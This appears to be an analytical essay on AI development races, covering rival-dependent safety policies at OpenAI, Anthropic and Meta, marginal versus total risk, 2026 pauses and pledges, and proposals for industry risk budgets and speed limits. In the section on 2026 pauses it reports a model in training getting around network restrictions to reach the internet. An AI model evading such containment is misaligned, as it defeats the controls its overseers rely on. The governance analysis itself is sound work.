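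Even knowing how a rival is behaving doesn't always help. In a version of the stopping game, each developer suspects that its rival may never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, but two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. With moderate trust, getting news of a rival's stop somewhat faster can make matters worse, because a developer that expects to hear quickly has less reason to stop first. Much faster news makes restraint possible again. Tan likewise thinks that mutual verification would slow development but could become unstable near the end, when one player might break away to win the race.

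### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

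Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which tied players shared. Each Unsafe choice added to the chance that a winner would then lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Losing players did not face this risk and kept their earnings from the rounds.

The researchers found no difference in how often people played Safe at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though they had predicted more Safe play at 90%. Unsafe play was common even at 90%. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

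The payoffs suggest a reason. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets them out in full. The table shows what a player could expect from always choosing the same action over an average race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
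| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, it is better to match the rival, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A player who understood this would pay more attention to the rival's choices than to the maximum risk.

People did roughly that. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence that players chose Unsafe more often when they fell behind, the idea that gives the paper its title, is weaker. If both players had just played Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated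 effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game through seven commercial or open services, and added races with up to five players. They checked whether the models understood the game before interpreting any choices. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Renaming the possible answers or supplying correct arithmetic could change how a model played later, even though the rules were the same. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still react very differently to a rival's last move or to being behind. Adding players had no common effect across models, so the results don't clearly support the theory that more competitors make a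 race more dangerous. They are better evidence about the tested models and prompts than about competition.

The human experiment is more informative about competition, but it tests only part of the theory. A setback ruined one player and left the other unharmed, so the experiment could not show whether people hold back when a catastrophe would harm both. Players learned their rival's move after every round, whereas AI developers can hide their work for months. The players also could not pause or do research to make fast development safer, and they did not answer to investors or a board.

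The experiment makes it more plausible that people in a race respond to what they see a rival do, even when matching the rival exposes them to a large risk. It cannot show how strongly a company would respond. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how developers' testing times and release decisions change after a rival launches a new model or announces a delay.

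## Company safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published a safety policy under which a rival's progress or carelessness can change the company's own requirements. The risk that one developer may take under its policy therefore depends partly on another developer's model.

These policies rely, openly or not, on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk a system poses, regardless of what rivals have done. Marginal risk is only what the system adds to the risk from rivals' systems. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, its absolute risk includes every attack someone might carry out with its help. Its marginal risk excludes the attacks that the same people would otherwise have carried out with another company's model.

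Companies have a good argument for looking at marginal risk. Suppose that 100 people want help with an attack, and 90 of them can already get it from a rival's model. A second company that blocks the same requests can stop at most the other ten, and its filters will also turn away some legitimate researchers. The company might protect more people by working on dangers that its own decisions still affect.

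Some developers go further and argue that their presence lowers the total risk, because less careful companies would otherwise lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive makes the related argument that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers (Amodei, 2026).

Both arguments take the rivals' conduct as given. They are weaker if a company's decision changes what its rivals do.

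### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires sufficient safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for those with "Critical" capabilities.

A section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

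Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the policy, gives the conditions immediately after that statement. These conditions make the clause much narrower than the statement alone suggests, but how narrow depends on how the two companies' risks overlap.

Suppose developer B has such a clause and a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster. Developer A releases an equally capable model with a 4% yearly risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 4.96%. If B loosened its safeguards until its own risk was 3%, that chance would rise to 6.88%. This increase is meaningful by any ordinary standard, so the clause should prevent B from loosening its safeguards.

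Now suppose that anyone who could cause a disaster with B's model could cause the same one with A's. The total is 4% whether B's own risk is 1% or 3%, so B may loosen its safeguards and triple its absolute risk while its marginal risk stays at zero.

B's decision to loosen its safeguards would start to affect the total risk once A improved. If B had stayed at 1%, A could have cut the total from 4% to 1% by matching B's safeguards. With B at 3%, the same effort by A lowers the total only to 3%, so B's decision removes two thirds of the benefit until B tightens again. The clause requires B to tighten, because B's safeguards must stay more protective than A's. But it sets no deadline, and B would first have to find out that A had improved.

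Requiring a developer to stay more protective than its rival prevents one kind of downward spiral. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could not use it to loosen its rules further, because no rival would be less careful. The others could loosen their rules almost to its level, but this would not allow it to go lower. However, the least careful developer may have no such clause, and a new entrant may be even less careful.

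The effect on a risk budget could be large. If five developers have shares of 1% each and one breaches its share by running a 4% risk, the five risks sum to 8%. If the other four all moved to just under 4%, the sum would be nearly 20%. The true total could still be about 4% if the risks overlapped completely, but would be about 18.5% if they were independent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the increase in the independent case, provided each company can tell whether the risks are independent or overlap.

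The argument about available substitutes also applies mainly to misuse. A rival's misaligned model does not usually make OpenAI's own misaligned model less dangerous. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious users and a misaligned model that causes harm on its own, but the clause covers safeguards in a whole capability area without treating the two dangers separately. Only the general condition about overall risk prevents OpenAI from relaxing its controls on a misaligned model because a rival has been careless about misuse.

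Confirming that a rival is careless may also be difficult. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI often lacks the information that its own clause requires, and would have to leave the clause unused or rely on weaker evidence than "rigorously confirm" suggests.

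Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not attach the competitor clause's conditions to this judgment, so a rival's release could affect the decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

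The thresholds for dangerous capabilities are more stable. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model does not stop OpenAI's model from counting as High and needing protection. The rival's release can still change how much protection OpenAI requires.

It is unclear whether the competitor clause will survive. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By early December it did not seem to have published the new text or announced any use of the clause.

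In the meantime, OpenAI kept applying the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May, covers models under the EU's AI Act and keeps the older policy in use alongside it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two weeks after the rewrite announcement, classifies the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and links to its 2025 post about the framework. The clause also covers Critical systems, so it now applies to a kind of model that OpenAI has.

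### Having a lead and being unique

Anthropic's policy depends on how close its rivals are. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose a developer with this rule is a year ahead and its safeguards fall short. It has time to pause. A rival then releases a model that cuts the lead to two months. The developer's model and safeguards have not changed, but it no longer has the lead that would have justified a pause. Even a well-protected release by a rival can therefore increase the risk that the first developer allows itself to take.

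Significant leads may be rare. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports Amodei's view that U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, a rule that only a company with such a lead should pause will seldom apply.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of 2025, Meta would instead stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios, if it could not reduce the risk. Suppose developer B's model meets this description, and developer A then releases a model that enables the same attack. Read literally, the rule no longer requires B to stop, because B's model is no longer unique. But if "uniquely" means compared with what people could do without advanced AI, A's release makes no difference.

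| Policy | What the rival does | What may happen to the company's own limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards may fall, but must stay above the rival's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catches up, with or without good safeguards | The company need not pause |
| Meta, 2025 | Releases a system that enables the same attack | On a literal reading, the company need not stop development |

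### When every contribution is small

If "uniquely" is read literally, two developers whose models enable the same attack could both go ahead, because neither model enables it uniquely. Marginal risk has the same fault whenever several developers can cause the same catastrophe.

Hold every developer's conduct fixed. The marginal risk of developer $i$ is then the chance that it fails and nobody else does:

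$$M_i = P(\text{at least one fails}) - P(\text{at least one other fails}) = P(\text{only } i \text{ fails})$$

Adding these amounts for all developers gives the chance that exactly one fails, which leaves out every case in which two or more fail. The figures below are for the earlier example of five developers with a 1% risk each.

| How the failures relate | Chance of at least one failure | Each developer's marginal risk | Sum of marginal risks |
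|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Independent | 4.90% | 0.96% | 4.80% |
| Uncertain technology | 4.1% | 0.66% | 3.3% |
| Fully dependent | 1% | 0 | 0 |

If the five developers' risks are fully dependent, each developer can correctly claim that withdrawing alone would not reduce the 1% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to zero if all five withdrew.

If the risks are small and independent, each developer's marginal risk is roughly the total divided by the number of developers. Critics of the marginal test have argued that it therefore gives developers little excuse. With only about three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total, and an unacceptable risk of human extinction would hardly become acceptable at a tenth of its size.

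At high risks this estimate can be far too high. Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone. Whichever developer gets there first has a 10% chance of having aligned its system. An aligned system would prevent later disasters, and a misaligned one would kill everyone. The chance of doom is

$$(1 - 0.2^3) \times 0.9 = 89.28\%$$

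One developer alone would run a 72% risk. A second would add 14.4 percentage points, bringing the risk to $(1 - 0.2^2) \times 0.9$, or 86.4%. The third would add only 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total for all three.

Each of the three developers can count itself as the third, adding only 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These marginal risks sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the true total. All three developers would therefore pass a rule that let each add up to three points, even though the chance that everyone dies would be 89%.

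The figure of 2.88 is correct for someone who can stop one developer but cannot influence the other two. A government that can stop all three needs the 89.28% figure instead. Marginal risk is useful for judging a single decision, but it is the wrong measure for a regulator judging a policy under which several developers make the same decision.

The example also leaves out competition. Suppose that with only two developers, each would take enough time to have a 20% chance of aligning its system, and that the third developer's arrival cuts this chance to 10% for all three. The chance of doom then rises from 76.8% to 89.28%, so the third developer adds about 12.5 points instead of 2.88. Similarly, the fifth developer in the earlier example added three points although its own risk was only one. Marginal risk can therefore exceed a developer's own risk if the assessor counts how rivals respond.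 OpenAI's condition about overall risk allows for this effect, but the framework contains no method for estimating it.

Critics also compare AI companies with laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. If one laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that another is equally careless does not excuse it. The marginal test leads to the same conclusion, because two independent laboratories have a joint risk of 1.99%, and each adds 0.99 points. A developer has an excuse under the test only when the harms overlap. The remaining objection is a moral one, that a developer should not put everyone's life at risk even if someone else would.

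Another objection is that if new models are always compared with the latest systems, a company can make each addition look smaller by releasing more often, without slowing down. Ten companies that each add one percentage point a month together add about ten points a month, yet every release may pass a test that compares it with the previous month's models. A baseline fixed in a particular year, like the one OpenAI uses for biological capabilities, avoids this problem. A limit on the total increase per month would too.

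### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work. Both had seen their models break into real systems that summer, and both faced pressure from the public and from lawmakers. These common causes could explain their restraint without any interaction between the companies. Showing interaction requires evidence that one developer did something because of what the other had done.

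OpenAI paused work after its own incidents. Constantin reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold after the Hugging Face breach and the finding that Astra might be Critical. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increased their computing use by roughly 20%. On 20 September, a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

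OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and cited it as a decision it made without knowing what standards its rivals followed. If that is right, the pause is evidence against the simplest account of a race, in which no developer slows down unless its rivals do too. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and another escape could have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did.

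In its clearest act of restraint, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI reported Amodei as saying that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that it could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress. He called six weeks "substantial" given how close the companies are. In Gan's race model, if one of three evenly matched developers arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 31%.

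Anthropic delayed without a large lead, judging by Amodei's own account of the gaps between companies. Its policy did not obviously require the delay, so the rule about leads is an imperfect guide to what the company will do. Investors did not visibly punish the delay, and the share price rose 15.9% that day, but one day's trading in a stock that had been public for less than two weeks cannot show what they thought of it.

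The best evidence that AI companies respond to each other's safety commitments concerns access for outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for pacing and pledged that his company would match the commitment. Anthropic gave METR staff such access in October. In November, OpenAI began its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

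In this case, one company made a commitment, a rival publicly promised to match it, and the rival then acted. That is stronger evidence of influence than two companies pausing in the same season. OpenAI might have brought in evaluators anyway after the Hugging Face breach, though its public promise makes some influence likely. Bringing in evaluators also slows a company much less than a pause does, so the case shows that a rival can copy a safety practice, but not that it would match a delay.

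The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September is weaker evidence. It sets no limit on speed, and because all six companies signed it together, it does not show whether any of them acted because of another.

OpenAI published its proposals for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The timing suggests a reaction, but OpenAI may have prepared the proposals earlier and only chosen the day in response. OpenAI called for common standards so that more careful developers would not fall behind. This is evidence that its leaders believe careful developers can fall behind without such standards, or find it useful to say so.

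OpenAI also published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hoping that it could become part of a shared standard. The figures could help rivals see how fast OpenAI is moving. However, InfoCom reports that they come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

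| Event | Reason or prompt | Evidence of a response to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its own breach and Astra's abilities | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | Its own model evaded network restrictions | None |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | A pledge to match Anthropic's commitment | Fairly strong |
| White House Accord | A joint agreement | Unclear |
| Anthropic's delay | A higher standard of safety | None stated |
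| OpenAI's November proposals | A call for shared standards | Timing only |

### What companies do alone and what they ask of everyone

Amodei's proposals for legislation offer an indirect clue about competition. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. So far, Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of only 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, which is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait he would require of every developer.

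One would expect this gap if waiting alone put a company at a disadvantage. It could also have a more ordinary explanation, such as a company testing a new procedure before extending it. Amodei argues that voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough and that the requirements must eventually bind all frontier developers.

Amodei also claims that competition can spread good practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him advising new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Amodei says that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a helpful interaction between companies, but the evidence is one executive's recollection of his own company's influence. As the blogger notes, recruits who want to fit in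 may also name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

The same blogger thinks Anthropic's strategy sets off two races, because a company that stays at the frontier to set an example also pushes rivals to build superintelligence sooner. According to the post, Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. If so, a developer that wanted only to spread good practice could slow down somewhat without losing its influence, though it would still have commercial reasons not to.

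Neither company had stopped competing by December. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that both kept releasing frontier models after promising to slow down, and that they said they aimed to moderate the work, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced its delay.

Earlier that month METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. This does not show that the September pledges failed, since most of that year came before them. A training delay that starts in January would also take months to affect the models customers see. A better test would be whether OpenAI or another rival changes its training schedule while Anthropic waits, and can explain the change.

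## Proposed AI risk budgets, tested against dependence

Companies can loosen the rules they write for themselves when a rival is careless or catches up. An industry-wide risk budget might prevent this, and four proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of one. But most of them add up risks within a single developer or system, so they leave out dependence between developers.

### What each proposal adds up

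SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. SaferAI wants regulators to set this figure, but until they do, it recommends that each developer set its own and divide it among the capabilities it is developing, which applies a limit defined for all AI systems to a single company. One sample tolerance is a chance of at most 10% per year that "an LLM" (a large language model) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If "an LLM" means one developer's models, five compliant developers could together run a 41% risk per year if their failures are independent, and up to 50% if they are not. If it means anyone's models, no developer can tell from its own tests whether the limit holds.

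The framework's comparison with aviation also mistakes part of a risk budget for the total. It gives one catastrophe per billion flight hours as the FAA's accepted rate. In the budget behind that rule, this is the share for a single kind of failure, and the total for all system failures is a hundred times higher.

SaferAI's scheme is detailed about risk within one company. Developers pair each dangerous-capability threshold with a required level of protection, and stop development if they cannot reach that level. They also keep a register of risks, but the suggested entry for each risk gives only the level for the developer's riskiest model, which leaves out the risk its other models add. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. None of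 these four headings covers how one company's risk relates to another's.

*CENTRY* is a design for software that monitors a deployed AI system and adjusts its data, hardware or models when the estimated risk gets too high. Each of these three components has its own risk budget, but the paper does not claim that they are causally independent. If bad data makes a flaw in the model worse, the calibration procedure assigns the extra risk to one of them. Interactions among several AI systems would need additional terms, which the paper mentions but does not include.

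The goal in *CENTRY* is to keep every component within its budget over a set period with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose five developers each achieve this with $\delta$ at 5%. If their overruns are independent, there is a 77% chance that all five stay within budget. If the overruns always coincide, the chance rises to 95%, but in the remaining 5% of cases all five exceed their budgets together. Each developer's monitor would show the same 95% in both cases.

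*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. For cyberattacks, it adds up the extra harm that AI makes possible across the routes an attacker could take:

$$\Delta E = \sum_j \left(E_j^{\text{AI}} - E_j^{\text{baseline}}\right), \qquad E_j = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

Here $N_j$ is the yearly number of attempts by route $j$, $P_j$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the harm from each success. The baseline is a world without AI assistance.

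An attack has several stages, and the calculation multiplies their success rates without allowing for correlation between stages or differences between attackers. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the others pass each stage 10% of the time. Multiplying the average rate of 50% across the three stages gives 12.5%, but the true success rate is 36.5%.

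Adding the results across developers can instead overstate the total. If any one of five models would let the same attackers do an extra $100 million of damage, each developer's figure is $100 million. These figures add up to $500 million, but the five models together allow only $100 million of extra damage.

The paper discusses interaction between companies, though its formula leaves it out. It argues that when one company adopts weaker thresholds, others face pressure to do the same, and that a common minimum would reduce this pressure. The method is still far from ready for use, because the cyber figures are illustrative guesses and the evidence on biological risks is too thin to support any numerical threshold.

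The fourth proposal is the AI Futures Project's system of risk caps, which supplied Gan's main inputs. In its illustration, regulation lowers three companies' combined risk to about 40%. If assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the cap needed to keep the total at 40% would depend on how the companies' failures were related. It would be 13.3% per company if at most one could fail, 15.7% if the failures were independent, and 40% if the companies could only fail together.

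*AI 2040*, a later plan from the same group (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), limits the whole industry more directly. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its scenario, the participating countries let their production of computing power and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. This limits developers' resources without requiring anyone to divide the risk among developers.

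### One test for all four

Suppose five developers each report a yearly risk of 1%, which is within their shares. Researchers then discover a flaw in a training technique that all five use, and the flaw adds two percentage points to each developer's risk. Finally, one developer speeds up, and the other four cut their testing to keep pace. The table shows what each scheme would probably register, judging by its design.

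| Scheme | Five reports of compliance | A shared flaw comes to light | One rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework | Five separate passes | New estimates at the developers that hear of it | Little, unless developers track rivals' pace |
| CENTRY | Five sets of ratings | Nothing until the flaw affects a system's behaviour | Nothing until a system behaves differently |
| Harmonised thresholds | Five comparable results | New estimates for all five, if the shared method covers the flaw | The rival's jump, if it breaks the trend in AI progress |
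| A cap on each company | Five estimates below the cap | Five higher estimates, if assessors share the news | Higher estimates, if assessors re-examine all five |

After the discovery, a regulator who added up the five corrected risks would get 15%. If the flaw can only affect all five developers at once, and their other risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 6.8%. The chance that all five fail has risen from 1 in 10 billion to 2%. None of the schemes, as described, would produce either the 6.8% or the 2% figure.

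Two features of SaferAI's framework would help. Developers would report incidents to an industry body or a regulator, so news of the flaw could spread. They would also do most of their risk work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. Under the framework, developers would also watch for outside changes, such as criminals' growing use of language models, and they could include their rivals' pace among these.

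Harmonised thresholds have their own weakness. A flaw in the shared test would make all five results wrong in the same direction, although one correction would then fix all five.

A cap on each company works best when a rival speeds up, provided assessors update their estimates promptly and the government enforces the cap. But assessors may disagree about a danger that everyone shares. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a commentary on the AI Futures scenario, includes an episode where researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release. Because all research is public, companies everywhere notice quickly. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators and outside risk assessors are alarmed because it could invalidate safety checks done before release.

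### When simple shares are good enough

Regulators have good reason to keep shares simple. If the shares cover every cause of failure, including shared ones, Boole's inequality makes their sum a safe upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, so the regulator does not have to guess a correlation. In the test, the 15% is too high only because adding the shares counts the shared flaw five times.

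Simple shares are also practical. An auditor can check one developer without knowing its rivals' secrets, and a developer that exceeds its share cannot argue that part of the excess belongs to somebody else. Even a simple sum would improve on company frameworks, which often contain no criteria for total risk.

This defence works if the regulator cares only about whether at least one catastrophe happens, if the shares limit true risks and not just estimates, and if those risks stay the same after measurement. Interaction between developers affects the last condition, but common causes do not. In the final step of the test, the true risks of all five developers rise, while their compliance reports still show the old figures.

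More frequent audits may not solve this. If auditors visit the developers in turn and each developer slows down for its own audit, every report could be accurate on the day of the visit without all five developers ever being within their shares at once. Boole's inequality applies to risks that hold at the same time, but the regulator would be adding up figures from five different dates.

### A budget with a line for shared causes

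One fix is to give shared causes their own allowance instead of counting them in the developers' shares. The following budget uses invented allowances and assumes that the developers' own causes of failure are independent and that a shared cause makes all five developers fail.

| Line | Allowance per year | At least one catastrophe | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own causes, including 0.1 points for pressure from rivals | 0.9% for each of five | 4.5% | 0.08% |
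| Causes shared by all five | 0.5%, counted once | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | | 5.0% | 0.58% |

Shared causes account for 10% of the first total and 86% of the second. If the regulator also wanted to keep the chance of two or more catastrophes below 0.3%, it would have to cut the allowance for shared causes by more than half. Making the developers safer one by one could lower that chance by at most 0.08 percentage points.

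Each developer's full risk in this budget is 1.4%, which would exceed a simple limit of 1%. The five risks add up to 7% because the sum counts the shared 0.5% five times. Putting the shared risk on a separate line therefore allows each developer a higher risk while still limiting the total to 5%, and it also shows the joint risk.

The shared allowance is hard to choose because nobody seems to have measured what fraction of an AI developer's catastrophic risk comes from shared causes, the counterpart of the beta factor for reactors. If each developer's total risk is 1%, the chance of two or more catastrophes is 0.18% when that fraction is 0.1 and 0.52% when it is 0.5. Better evidence may also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence is probably only a few years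 away. For now, a regulator could set a limit on joint risk and require developers to argue that the risk from their shared causes stays below it.

A separate budget line for shared risks would also give every developer an incentive to classify its own risks as shared, because shared risks do not count against its own allocation. The regulator could respond by accepting a cause as shared only after finding it at two or more developers, and by making someone responsible for reducing it. Otherwise, no developer would have to keep to the part of the budget set aside for shared risks.

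### Finding out what developers share

Filling in the shared line requires examining all the developers together, much as the NRC's analysts did with two reactors. A joint assessment would list the training methods, data, tests and suppliers that several developers rely on, and estimate what would happen if each failed. The assessors would need access to every company's secrets and enough independence to publish unwelcome results.

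They would also need better methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that each widening of a test, from a model to a system to several interacting agents, brings in more sources of variation. An assessment of five companies would be wider than any of these tests, so it would probably have to deal with even more variation.

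Forecasts of the total risk are an easier check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute also asked many of its questions under particular scenarios of AI progress, to partly separate out the risk from rapid progress. If the forecasters have considered dependence, a forecast for the whole industry accounts for it without anyone having to add up shares. A regulator could compare the forecast with the sum of the developers' own estimates. A large gap would show that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was dependence, a missed danger or poor forecasting.

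Reporting common suppliers and methods would be easier than a full joint assessment. SaferAI's proposed register records who is responsible for each risk, how large it is and what protects against it. Another entry could name the outside firms, tests and training methods that each risk estimate depends on. A regulator comparing these registers could have learned, before anything went wrong at Irregular, that four developers used it.

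Current reporting duties mostly begin after an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty's scope is legally uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software library RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. Reporting has also received less work than some other parts of risk management. Ziosi and colleagues left it out of their list of open problems to keep the list manageable.

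Reports would be more useful if they included causes. *CENTRY* proposes a database that links an AI system's behaviour to evidence about what caused it, drawn from audits, experiments and incident investigations. If developers pooled these records, finding a flaw at one company could help monitors detect it at the others.

### Making developers less alike

Once a regulator knew what developers had in common, it could require some of them to use something else. Tests would be the least expensive thing to vary. If two tests each miss a danger 10% of the time, independently, both miss it only 1% of the time. If a fifth of each test's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about 2.6% of the time, which is still much better than relying on one test.

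Regulators can require diversity and still harmonise thresholds, because developers can use different tests to check whether they have reached the same limit. If the tests disagree, the regulator has a warning that a single common test could not provide.

Training methods are harder to diversify because the regulator would need evidence that the alternatives fail under different conditions, and would have to choose which developers must switch.

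### A common limit on speed

None of these repairs prevents one developer's speed from raising another's risk. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. A limit that every developer has to obey, like the common rule in Gan's model, removes that disadvantage.

The idea has some support within the industry. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. In September, Amodei said he hoped the leading companies could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Amodei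 expects rival countries to find it harder to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI than on tests before release or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a narrower limit in case slowing down becomes necessary. The government would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. One of their criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they worry about badly designed regulation.

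Incentives may also be too weak, because a developer that turned them down could still pull ahead and put pressure on the others. A binding limit would avoid this, but the regulator would need a reliable measure of speed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* offers a starting point. Its threshold for automated AI research compares a new model with the existing trend in AI progress. To use this as a speed limit, the regulator would have to fix the trend in advance. If the regulator kept recalculating it from the latest models, developers could all speed up together and the faster pace could look normal.

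A working speed limit would make the rest of the budget easier to stay within. A January audit would be a better guide to a developer's risk in December, and the allowance for pressure from rivals could be small. The limit would not remove a flaw that all five developers share, but it would give them more time to find it.
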